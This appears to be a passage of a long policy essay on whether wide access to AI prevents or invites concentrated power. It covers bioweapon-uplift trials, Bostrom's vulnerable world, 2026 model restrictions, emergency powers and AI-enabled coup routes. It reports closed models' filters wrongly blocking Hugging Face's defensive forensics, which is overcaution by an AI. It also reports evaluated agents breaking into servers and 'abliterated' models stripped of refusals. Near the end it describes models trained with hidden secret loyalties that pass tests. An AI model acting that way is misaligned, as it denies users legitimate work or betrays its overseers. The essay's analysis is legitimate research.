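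The second supplier must also want to help. Suppose a consolidator needs five years, and each year there is a 20% chance that some state with good models and chips will break the blockade. The blockade then has a 33% chance of lasting long enough. If the yearly chance is only 5%, because the other supplier would rather sell hosted access or fears retaliation, the blockade's chance rises to 77%. The blockade could last without the two suppliers agreeing on anything. In the autumn of 2026, the United States restricted chips and China moved towards licensing weights, each mainly with the other in mind, and countries that make neither chips nor models had less certain access to both.

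Such countries could prepare by storing weights and buying more chips than they currently need. This could make a blockade take effect much more slowly and give a second supplier more time to change its mind, though it would not keep these countries near the frontier.

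## Whether dangerous capabilities in many hands lead to central control

A country that stores model weights in case of a blockade also keeps whatever dangerous capabilities those models have. This is a problem for the sixth premise of the counterweight argument, that diffusion does not itself cause consolidation. Critics of the premise expect diffusion to lead to lock-in in three steps: wide access to AI lets small groups do enormous harm, frightened governments respond by watching everyone and bringing AI under central control, and that control becomes permanent. Diffusion causes lock-in by this route only if all three steps happen, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

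### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Few people can build a nuclear weapon, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department and confiscate glass, but someone would work out or leak the secret, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. In that world, he expects that extortionists, people seeking revenge and a few who only wanted to see what would happen would destroy many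 cities.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something at least as bad. The default condition has three features:

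- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are involved.
- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

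He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | Where the danger comes from | His example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
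| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to try it |

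The worry about AI in many hands mainly concerns Type 1 vulnerabilities, which depend on both how easy a technology is to use and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

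He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 8%. If AI made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, it would rise to about 55%. Only one has to succeed, as with the twenty rivals trying to stop a consolidator, so larger numbers raise the chance of catastrophe just as they raise the chance of preserving freedom.

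### Novices in a laboratory

In his July reply on open weights, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. He did not claim to have shown that this danger exists, and he wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

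Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But most such tests measure what a model knows, or what a novice can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, tested ten people without a science background on written questions and 47 with programming experience on coding and other computer tasks. Someone who does well on these tasks can still lack laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

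Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, which together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and were told only the broad goal of each task, so they had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

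Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. AI helped much less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

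With only nine completions in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole sequence. Its confidence interval is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters and with AI making success 2.6 times as likely. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every task, even when they did not finish.

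The trial used a harmless stand-in virus and participants who had no wish to hurt anyone. A terrorist might be more persistent than a student, or have more than eight weeks. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026 and better evidence about those that had already spread. If open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months, anyone could download models roughly as good as those in the trial by early 2026. The trial suggests that most novices who did so would still have failed at the laboratory work.

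The trial also leaves out people who already have training. A trained biologist needs less help than a novice and may know which of a model's suggestions are wrong. Far fewer people have this training, but a small group with money could hire one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the risk of misuse in general from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes a lot of compute and expertise. The open-model developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in this conclusion. The need for compute and expertise is also a temporary barrier, since smaller models soon catch up.

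### Attack and defence in software

Attackers already use AI to break into computers. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies, which found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. Simulated attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that open models give attackers useful help.

Defenders can use the same models, and in one case they needed an open one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of the model download site Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze what the attackers left behind. The safety filters on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

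This case supports the technology companies' claim in their July letter that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. It also shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. Investigating an attack and planning one involve many of the same requests, so a filter that blocks criminals will sometimes block their victims. The attackers in this case were a leading laboratory's own agents, so keeping AI in a few hands would not have prevented the attack.

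It was only one incident, and a host could avoid the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. Closed models also have an advantage in oversight. Because Anthropic could see how customers used its models, it discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. The maker of a downloaded model cannot see how people use it. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", a term for models altered so that they stop refusing requests.

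Defenders may still be better off in software than in biology. A software maker can send a finished fix to every user at almost no cost, while a vaccine requires a separate dose for every person. However, an attacker can also copy a working attack at almost no cost and use it on everyone who hasn't installed the fix. So defenders do well if they install fixes quickly, but many organisations are slow to do so.

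### Watching everyone

To protect a vulnerable world, Bostrom favours delaying the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, but he thinks stopping technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much against Type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause a catastrophe, would cut the risk by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or many thousands. The estimate assumes that this uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, while halving the number of willing people reduces it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

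That leaves what he calls preventive policing, the power to stop almost any individual or small group before they act. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. Policing would not be enough if a single state refused to do it, because a pathogen released there could kill people everywhere. Some dangers would therefore also require a global authority that could make every state comply.

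Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output at $140 per person per year. Finnveden and colleagues' figure for full-time monitoring by an AI with human-level ability comes to about $87,500 per person per year at 2022 prices. That price would have to fall 625-fold to reach $140, which would take about 11 to 36 years at the rates of decline they cite. A cheaper system that only flagged suspicious movements and passed them to human officers could arrive much sooner.

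Bostrom says he is not recommending any of this on balance. He writes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments with anything better. But he also argues that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could become public in days. He therefore suggests that building it in a time of calm, with safeguards, might carry less risk of tyranny than building it in a panic.

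The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. His example comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so governments should reduce the residual by resisting totalitarian movements. The novel is not evidence of how often this happens. If Bostrom's estimate is right, making the residual somewhat larger or smaller would not change the risk very much, which weakens both Ćirković's objection and his remedy.

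Ćirković's other, more useful proposal is that researchers map which inventions depend on which others, so that governments could identify dangerous technologies in advance and control only those. Bostrom's urn suggests that we learn a ball's colour only after we draw it, but engineers often know these dependencies. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could replace mass surveillance as protection against a biological black ball.

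### What governments and firms restricted in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of weaknesses in software. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a fixed set of companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than selling access to everyone, so that those companies could repair their systems first. The public version, Fable 5, followed in June with safeguards that passed requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation to a weaker model.

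On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced cyber abilities, which it calls "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. Trump had also pulled an earlier version over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The final order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*).

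Much of the order is about defence. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which government and industry will look for software flaws together and coordinate repairs. State and local authorities will also get more access to defensive AI tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

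Ten days later the government went much further and issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions.

Each of these measures concerned a new model that only its developer had, and none responded to harm done with widely available AI. The executive order covers models based on their ability, whether or not anyone can download them. Governments reacted less strongly to the spread of AI itself. The United States had imposed no general ban on open models by early December. The US order against DeepSeek and China's draft rules on exporting weights did concern open models, but rivalry between the two countries explains them at least as well as fear of small groups does.

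Still, the restrictions make little sense without the fear of diffusion. If Anthropic had been certain that Mythos would never reach an attacker, it would have had no reason to hold the model back. The expectation that a capability will spread can therefore lead to central control before it spreads. On this reading, progress at the frontier triggered the restrictions because of the fear that the new capabilities would spread. Slower progress at the frontier would probably have done more to prevent the restrictions than slower release of open weights.

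The measures were also far milder than those Bostrom describes. They controlled a handful of companies and did not require the government to monitor the public. Competition with China seems to have made them milder still, since worries about falling behind led Trump to delay the executive order. While a dangerous capability exists only in a few data centres, a government can restrict it with one letter to one company, without monitoring the public. If the same capability were in millions of downloaded files, no company could withdraw it, and a government determined to prevent misuse would have to monitor the people who had the files or the chips to run them. The spread of AI capabilities could therefore make central control harder to impose but much more intrusive if it were imposed.

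### Time to adapt

Another response to dangerous AI is to make society harder to harm. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions on access work only briefly, because other developers catch up. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which means a public model with Mythos's abilities would arrive within a year. Meanwhile, restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies and agencies, and give officials a way to punish companies that displease them. The paper also notes that the government's measures followed a public quarrel with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

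The Stimson Center would rather put the money and attention into defence. Mythos can find software flaws quickly, but the maintainers who have to fix them already struggle to keep up with the reports they receive. The administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right.

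Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that society should use this time to prepare instead of trying to prevent the spread for ever. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in few hands makes society more fragile by creating single points of failure. Their objection about security is the same one the open-letter companies made about suppliers.

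Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the danger. At a lag of four to seven months, open models would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or later if its jump in ability was unusually hard to copy. That is enough time to repair the most important programs if their owners work quickly, but not to replace old, hard-to-update equipment in hospitals and power stations. Amodei estimates that preparing defenses against a new pathogen would take several years, much longer than the buffer, so defenders who start when the ability appears at the frontier will finish too late.

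This is the strongest objection to relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't rule out resilience in biology. Some defences work against almost any airborne disease, including good masks, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. A government can buy these before anyone knows which pathogen is coming, so it doesn't have to do so within the buffer. Putting them in place takes years, though, and few governments have made much effort.

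Biological attacks also require physical materials, unlike software attacks. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would own a machine for making it at home. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff, and suppliers could check who their customers were. These controls would limit what people could do with a model's advice without limiting who had the model. They would fail if an attacker could get everything needed from unmonitored sources, or if one country refused to monitor its suppliers.

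Tse and colleagues list a society's resilience as one of four things a developer should weigh when setting a limit on the risk of releasing a model, along with where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. A society with good defences could then safely release models that would be too dangerous for one without them. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

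### Controls that ended and controls that stayed

Even an intrusive control is not lock-in if it ends with the emergency, and governments have sometimes given up such controls. Britain issued identity cards to its whole population in 1939, mainly to organise conscription and rationing. By 1950 officials were using them for 39 purposes. That December a driver called Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the senior judge criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

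After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Congress gave the authorities wider powers to demand business records under a section of the Patriot Act. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly. The National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020.

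Other controls have stayed. Before the First World War, people could cross many European borders without a passport. Governments introduced strict checks during the war and never returned to the earlier system. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the material for nuclear bombs and made the design of nuclear weapons secret. Congress has let private companies run reactors since 1954, but weapon designs remain secret.

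None of the lasting controls turned a democracy into a dictatorship. Nuclear secrecy is narrow, so it gives officials little power over ordinary life. Other controls ended because a judge, a leaker or a legislature could still object. Abolishing the identity cards took 13 years and ending the Patriot Act power took 19, which would be too slow against a government that used each year of control to secure several more. A surveillance system run by loyal AI would also have no employee like Snowden to expose it. Bostrom proposes designing such a system so that several independent bodies must give permission before anyone can use it, which would help only while they stayed independent.

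The economist Bryan Caplan warned on Econlib in 2008 that overblown fears of doomsday could cause a worse catastrophe by justifying a world government that then turned totalitarian. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He was writing long before AI made mass surveillance practical, so his estimate probably understates how easily such a government could keep power.

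Caplan singles out world government because it would have no rivals, and this is the part of his argument that matters most for diffusion. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that totalitarian states fall behind their rivals unless they expose future leaders to the kind of comparison that made Soviet communists lose their faith. A world government would not face this problem. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, agrees that a global totalitarian regime could outlast any earlier one. But even if a world government already existed, he would put the chance of it becoming totalitarian within a century or two far below 50%.

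A frightened government that takes control of AI only within its own borders has not yet locked in its power, because other states can still outperform it, shelter its critics and show its people a better life. Control that covered every state would remove those checks. A dangerous pathogen gives states a reason to want such control, since carelessness in one state can endanger all the others. Bostrom acknowledges that one superpower could, in theory, meet the requirements of his argument if it became dominant enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else.

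A global control could be narrower. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. Amodei thinks that China and the United States might agree to test whether models can help make biological weapons, because both would benefit. Inspectors who could examine such tests and the records of companies that make DNA would have little power over elections or armies, and every state would keep its own models and chips. The risk is that officials would find new uses for the inspectors, as British officials did for identity cards. If every major power had joined, no rival outside the agreement could offer an alternative.

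## Whether disorder caused by AI helps strongmen take power

An AI-designed plague would frighten every government, but AI could also do more ordinary damage that brings one person to power in one country without threatening civilisation. It could make fraud, hacking and armed violence easier, or put large numbers of people out of work. People could then stop trusting the police, banks and courts that fail to protect them, and support a leader who promises order. He could take emergency powers and keep them after the emergency ends. Political scientists have studied these later steps for decades, but the first step, in which AI causes the disorder, is newer and much less certain.

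### Why frightened people accept strong rulers

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear, and that their lives would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reasoned that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe and everyone has a reason to attack first. Sensible people would therefore agree among themselves to obey a sovereign. The sovereign is not a party to this agreement, so he cannot break it, and his subjects cannot withdraw from it. Their duty to obey ends only when he can no longer protect them.

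If AI makes weak people more dangerous to strong ones, it may help them stop a tyrant, as the counterweight argument holds, but it also brings society closer to the condition in which Hobbes thought people would want an absolute ruler. John Locke replied a generation later that accepting such a ruler for protection from your neighbours was like guarding against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat you. Locke was right about the danger, but a voter who has just lost her savings to a fraudster may worry more about fraud than about tyranny.

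The ruler's powers could outlast the danger because of a "ratchet effect", which the economic historian Robert Higgs describes in an article for Econlib. Governments grow quickly in wars and depressions and shrink afterwards, but not all the way back. Emergency rules stay in statutes and court rulings, and people get used to them. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Higgs also warns that spending is a poor measure of power. The US Social Security Act of 1935 extended the government's power at once but took two decades to have much effect on its spending.

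His figures for government spending as a percentage of national output include these:

| Year | Britain | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 26.2 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 30.0 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 32.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 60.1 |
| 1996 | 43.0 | 32.4 | 64.1 |

Britain fits the theory well, since its spending doubled across the First World War and never fell back. Sweden is harder to explain because, as the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out, it stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied in a post on Econlib (2014) that neutrality had been nearly as expensive as fighting, since government's share of output rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Swedish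 spending then returned to its earlier trend, whereas a ratchet would have kept it above that trend. Sweden's largest rise in the table came in peacetime, between 1960 and 1980.

Cross-country studies also disagree. *Crises and government* covers 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and finds that financial crises mostly had no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government. Inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over the next ten years. *And Yet It Grows* finds that governments of every ideology keep at least part of the growth in government that follows an economic crisis.

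This dispute matters less for strongmen than it might seem, because a government can be large without being under one person's control. Sweden's government spending equaled 64% of its output in 1996, when the country was a democracy with independent courts. The working-paper version of Bologna and Young's 70-country study is more relevant, because it reports that countries that spent more years in crisis had weaker legal systems. But weak legal systems might also cause crises.

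### Emergency powers and democratic decline

Most leaders who want extra powers can use an emergency clause already in their constitution. According to *State of Emergency*, an economic study of these clauses, nine out of ten constitutions have them, and at least 137 countries used them between 1985 and 2019.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) was the first statistical test of whether states of emergency endanger democracy. It covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, combining records of declared emergencies with ratings from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that asks more than 3,000 experts to score countries' democracy. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality, the paper found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state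 of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the estimate to 75%.

If a democracy without an emergency had a 2% chance of starting to erode each year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5% under an emergency. Over ten years, the chance would be 18% without an emergency and 30% under a continuous one, so most democracies would not start to erode in either case.

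They also reported in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. The article gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so it is hard to tell how much the emergency added. They argue that an emergency gives a leader both new powers and a respectable reason for wanting more. It can also outlast his time in office, because an opposition that wins office has less incentive to restore the old limits while it is trying to secure its own position.

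The main problem is reverse causation, since a democracy that is already failing may be more likely to declare an emergency. The paper's comparison with a fever allows for this, because a fever is a symptom that can also make the patient worse. Suppose half of all democracies are fragile. Each year 6% of them start to erode, and they are under emergency rule 40% of the time. In the healthy half, 1% start to erode each year, and they are under emergency rule 10% of the time. Democracies under an emergency would then start to erode at a rate of 5% a year and others at 3%, a difference of about two thirds, even if emergency powers had no effect. Controlling for income and inequality would remove only the part of this fragility that is associated with being poor or unequal.

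Natural disasters help test whether emergencies weaken democracy, because a government's political health does not cause hurricanes. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies declared over man-made events at home, but not to those declared after natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers alone do little harm, and that much depends on the political conflict around them. There are exceptions, such as Rafael Trujillo, who used a hurricane in 1930 as a pretext to impose martial law on the Dominican Republic and ruled it for decades. A wave of AI fraud or cyberattacks would be man-made, so it would belong with the emergencies linked to decline.

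Covid-19 was another partial test, since almost every country faced the same danger at once. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. The V-Dem Institute (2020) judged that about 55% of democracies committed no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, in their responses between March and December, and that ten were of particular concern. Nine months is too short to show which governments gave their emergency powers back, but *State of Emergency* finds that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency adds more to the executive's power.

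Emergency powers probably speed up democratic decline more often than they start it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively reaches a similar conclusion about terrorist attacks, which it says do most of their damage by speeding up the growth of the state and souring democratic politics. It also warns that the usual claims about terrorism and democracy have little theory or evidence behind them.

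### Four leaders who claimed emergency powers

Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori president in 1990, when annual inflation was above 7,000% and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path were murdering officials and villagers. His party held few seats in Congress. On 5 April 1992 he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and purged the courts. The army supported him, and polls found that roughly four in five Peruvians approved. That September, detectives caught Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán. The unit that found him had started work in 1990 and relied on patient surveillance, so the coup contributed little to the capture, but Fujimori benefited from Guzmán's arrest. A new constitution let him run again, and he won easily in 1995.

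Meanwhile Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was bribing judges, politicians and the owners of television stations, and filming the meetings. In September 2000 one tape leaked, and Canal N, a small cable channel that Montesinos did not control, broadcast it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax in November.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele controlled most of the state before the state of emergency began. His party won a large majority in 2021, and the new legislature immediately dismissed the top constitutional judges and the attorney general. In March 2022 the country suffered its largest surge in murders in recent history, according to EFE's *Four years of the state of exception in El Salvador* (2026). The Legislative Assembly's *Régimen de Excepción* (2022) then suspended constitutional rights, with the stated aim of restoring order and control of territory.

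El Salvador's 51st extension of its state of exception took effect on 31 May 2026. It passed by 57 votes to 1 and again suspended the right to legal defence, among other guarantees (The Tico Times, *El Salvador Extends State of Exception for 51st Time*, 2026). The emergency was still in force in July, according to Amnesty International (2026). By the government's count, police had arrested more than 92,000 gang members, about 1.5% of the population, and the country had recorded 1,111 homicide-free days since the emergency began (Dinero, *Legislature approves 51st extension of the state of emergency*, 2026). The state was supposed to charge or release 88,750 detainees by August 2025. Ten days before the deadline, Congress gave prosecutors until at least 2027 to prepare around 600 mass trials (The Tico Times, *El Salvador extends mass gang detentions until 2027*, 2025).

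Human Rights Watch describes torture and mass arbitrary detention in *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026) but agrees that gang violence has fallen markedly. It also reports that the legislature removed presidential term limits in July 2025, a change unrelated to gangs. EFE attributes broad public support for the state of emergency to the fall in murders.

India gave up its emergency powers. In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of election offences, and within two weeks she declared a national emergency. Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press, and the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention. But in 1977 she held an election and lost. The next government amended the constitution so that a leader could declare a national emergency only because of war, invasion or armed rebellion, and let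 courts review the decision.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how later leaders found other methods. It reports that Narendra Modi's government has used formal emergency powers in opposition-governed states since 2014, and that in 2018 and 2019 it combined such measures with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

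In South Korea, an attempt to take power failed in one night. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, some of whom hesitated. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 members had got inside and voted unanimously to lift martial law. Yoon later lost his office.

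These cases differ in whether there was visible disorder to end and whether anyone with authority could still refuse the leader. Peru and El Salvador had real violence that most people wanted stopped, and the violence then fell, so the leader could present his powers as a success. Yoon claimed to be saving the country from subversives, but there was no visible disorder for him to end, and someone with authority could still refuse him. Bukele had replaced the judges in advance, and Fujimori had the army behind him when he closed Congress. In India the Supreme Court gave way, and the country was saved by an election that Gandhi could have postponed again and probably expected to win. Peltz likewise found abuse less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate.

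### What AI has caused so far

None of these emergencies began with AI. Lührmann and Rooney's data and Peltz's data cover only years before ChatGPT's release. Disorder caused by AI does not appear to have led any government to declare a state of emergency or brought any leader to power.

There is good evidence that people have used AI to commit individual crimes. In early 2024, fraudsters used faked video of company executives to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to send them about $25 million. Criminals and state-linked groups have also used AI tools in cyberattacks. The evidence that AI has strengthened gangs or rebels is weaker. Everything beyond this is extrapolation, including the claim that such crimes will multiply until people lose faith in their institutions and turn to a strongman.

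V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts the level of democracy that the average person in the world experiences back at its 1978 level. This decline began long before people had capable AI, so a strongman's election win in 2027 would not be good evidence that disorder caused by AI put him in power.

Fraud may be a poor issue for a strongman. Bukele could arrest gang members and show people safer streets, but arresting 92,000 Salvadorans would not stop a fraudster in another country. A leader who promised to end online crime would have to control networks, payments or AI, and voters might not see results for years.

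Mass unemployment would be more likely to help a strongman, though its effects vary widely. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers, and an even larger share of Germans, were unemployed. In Germany, Hitler came to power, and his emergency decree after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until 1945. The United States elected Franklin Roosevelt and ended up with a permanently larger government, but it kept its courts and elections.

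### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

AI could also help a leader take power once there is disorder, whatever caused it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, for example, Wolfgang Kapp's soldiers took Berlin, but he gave up within days because a general strike paralysed the city, civil servants ignored him and the central bank refused him money. A leader who could replace soldiers, workers and officials with AI would not need their cooperation.

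A president could openly have military and police AI built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal, and justify this as a simple chain of command. Wide access to AI would help his opponents document his crimes and plan protests more efficiently, but it wouldn't let them stop armed robots. Open weights might even help him. If the only suitable models were hosted by their developers, the developers could refuse to make them obey illegal orders. But a government can retrain a model it has downloaded. The better remedy is to build military AI that refuses to help with a coup, and to buy it from several suppliers so that no small group controls it all.

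The second route is a secret loyalty, in which someone at a developer, or a hacker, could train a model to serve one person while it behaves normally in tests. The government and the army would then install it themselves. Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about the period when AI does most AI research, because a disloyal system could pass its loyalty to its successors while fewer people check the work. Wide access has mixed effects here too. Outsiders can study a model whose weights are public, and a country that uses many different models is less likely to find that all of them serve the same person. But the hidden triggers that activate a secret loyalty are hard to detect, and if everyone downloads one popular model, any secret loyalty in it spreads too.

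In the third route, a few people in a company or government have AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design new weapons, while nobody outside had AI good enough to notice or resist. Wide access directly counters this threat, since the plan works only if others lack comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities among several independent groups for this reason. But a group that kept its best model secret, or had a thousand times as many chips as others, would still have much of the advantage.

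### Whether wide access helps the ruler or his opponents

Alex Gladstein argues in the Journal of Democracy that activists have plenty of ideas but too few staff, and that AI assistants can partly make up for the shortage. He reports that the Human Rights Foundation has provided such tools to dozens of leading campaigners, including the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López and Srdja Popovic, whose student movement helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević in 2000. He says their work has grown dramatically. Gladstein is an advocate describing his own programme, and he doesn't claim that it has brought down a government yet.

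A ruler can use the same AI assistants as his opponents, and he also has police files, prisons and usually more chips, so timing matters a great deal. Before he controls the courts and the press, an opposition that can investigate quickly and reach many people may stop him, because a judge or parliament can still act on what it finds. Afterwards, the opposition needs a channel he does not own, such as Canal N. A model on a private laptop can help people write the story, but they still need a way to publish it and enough officials who will abandon the ruler when they hear it.

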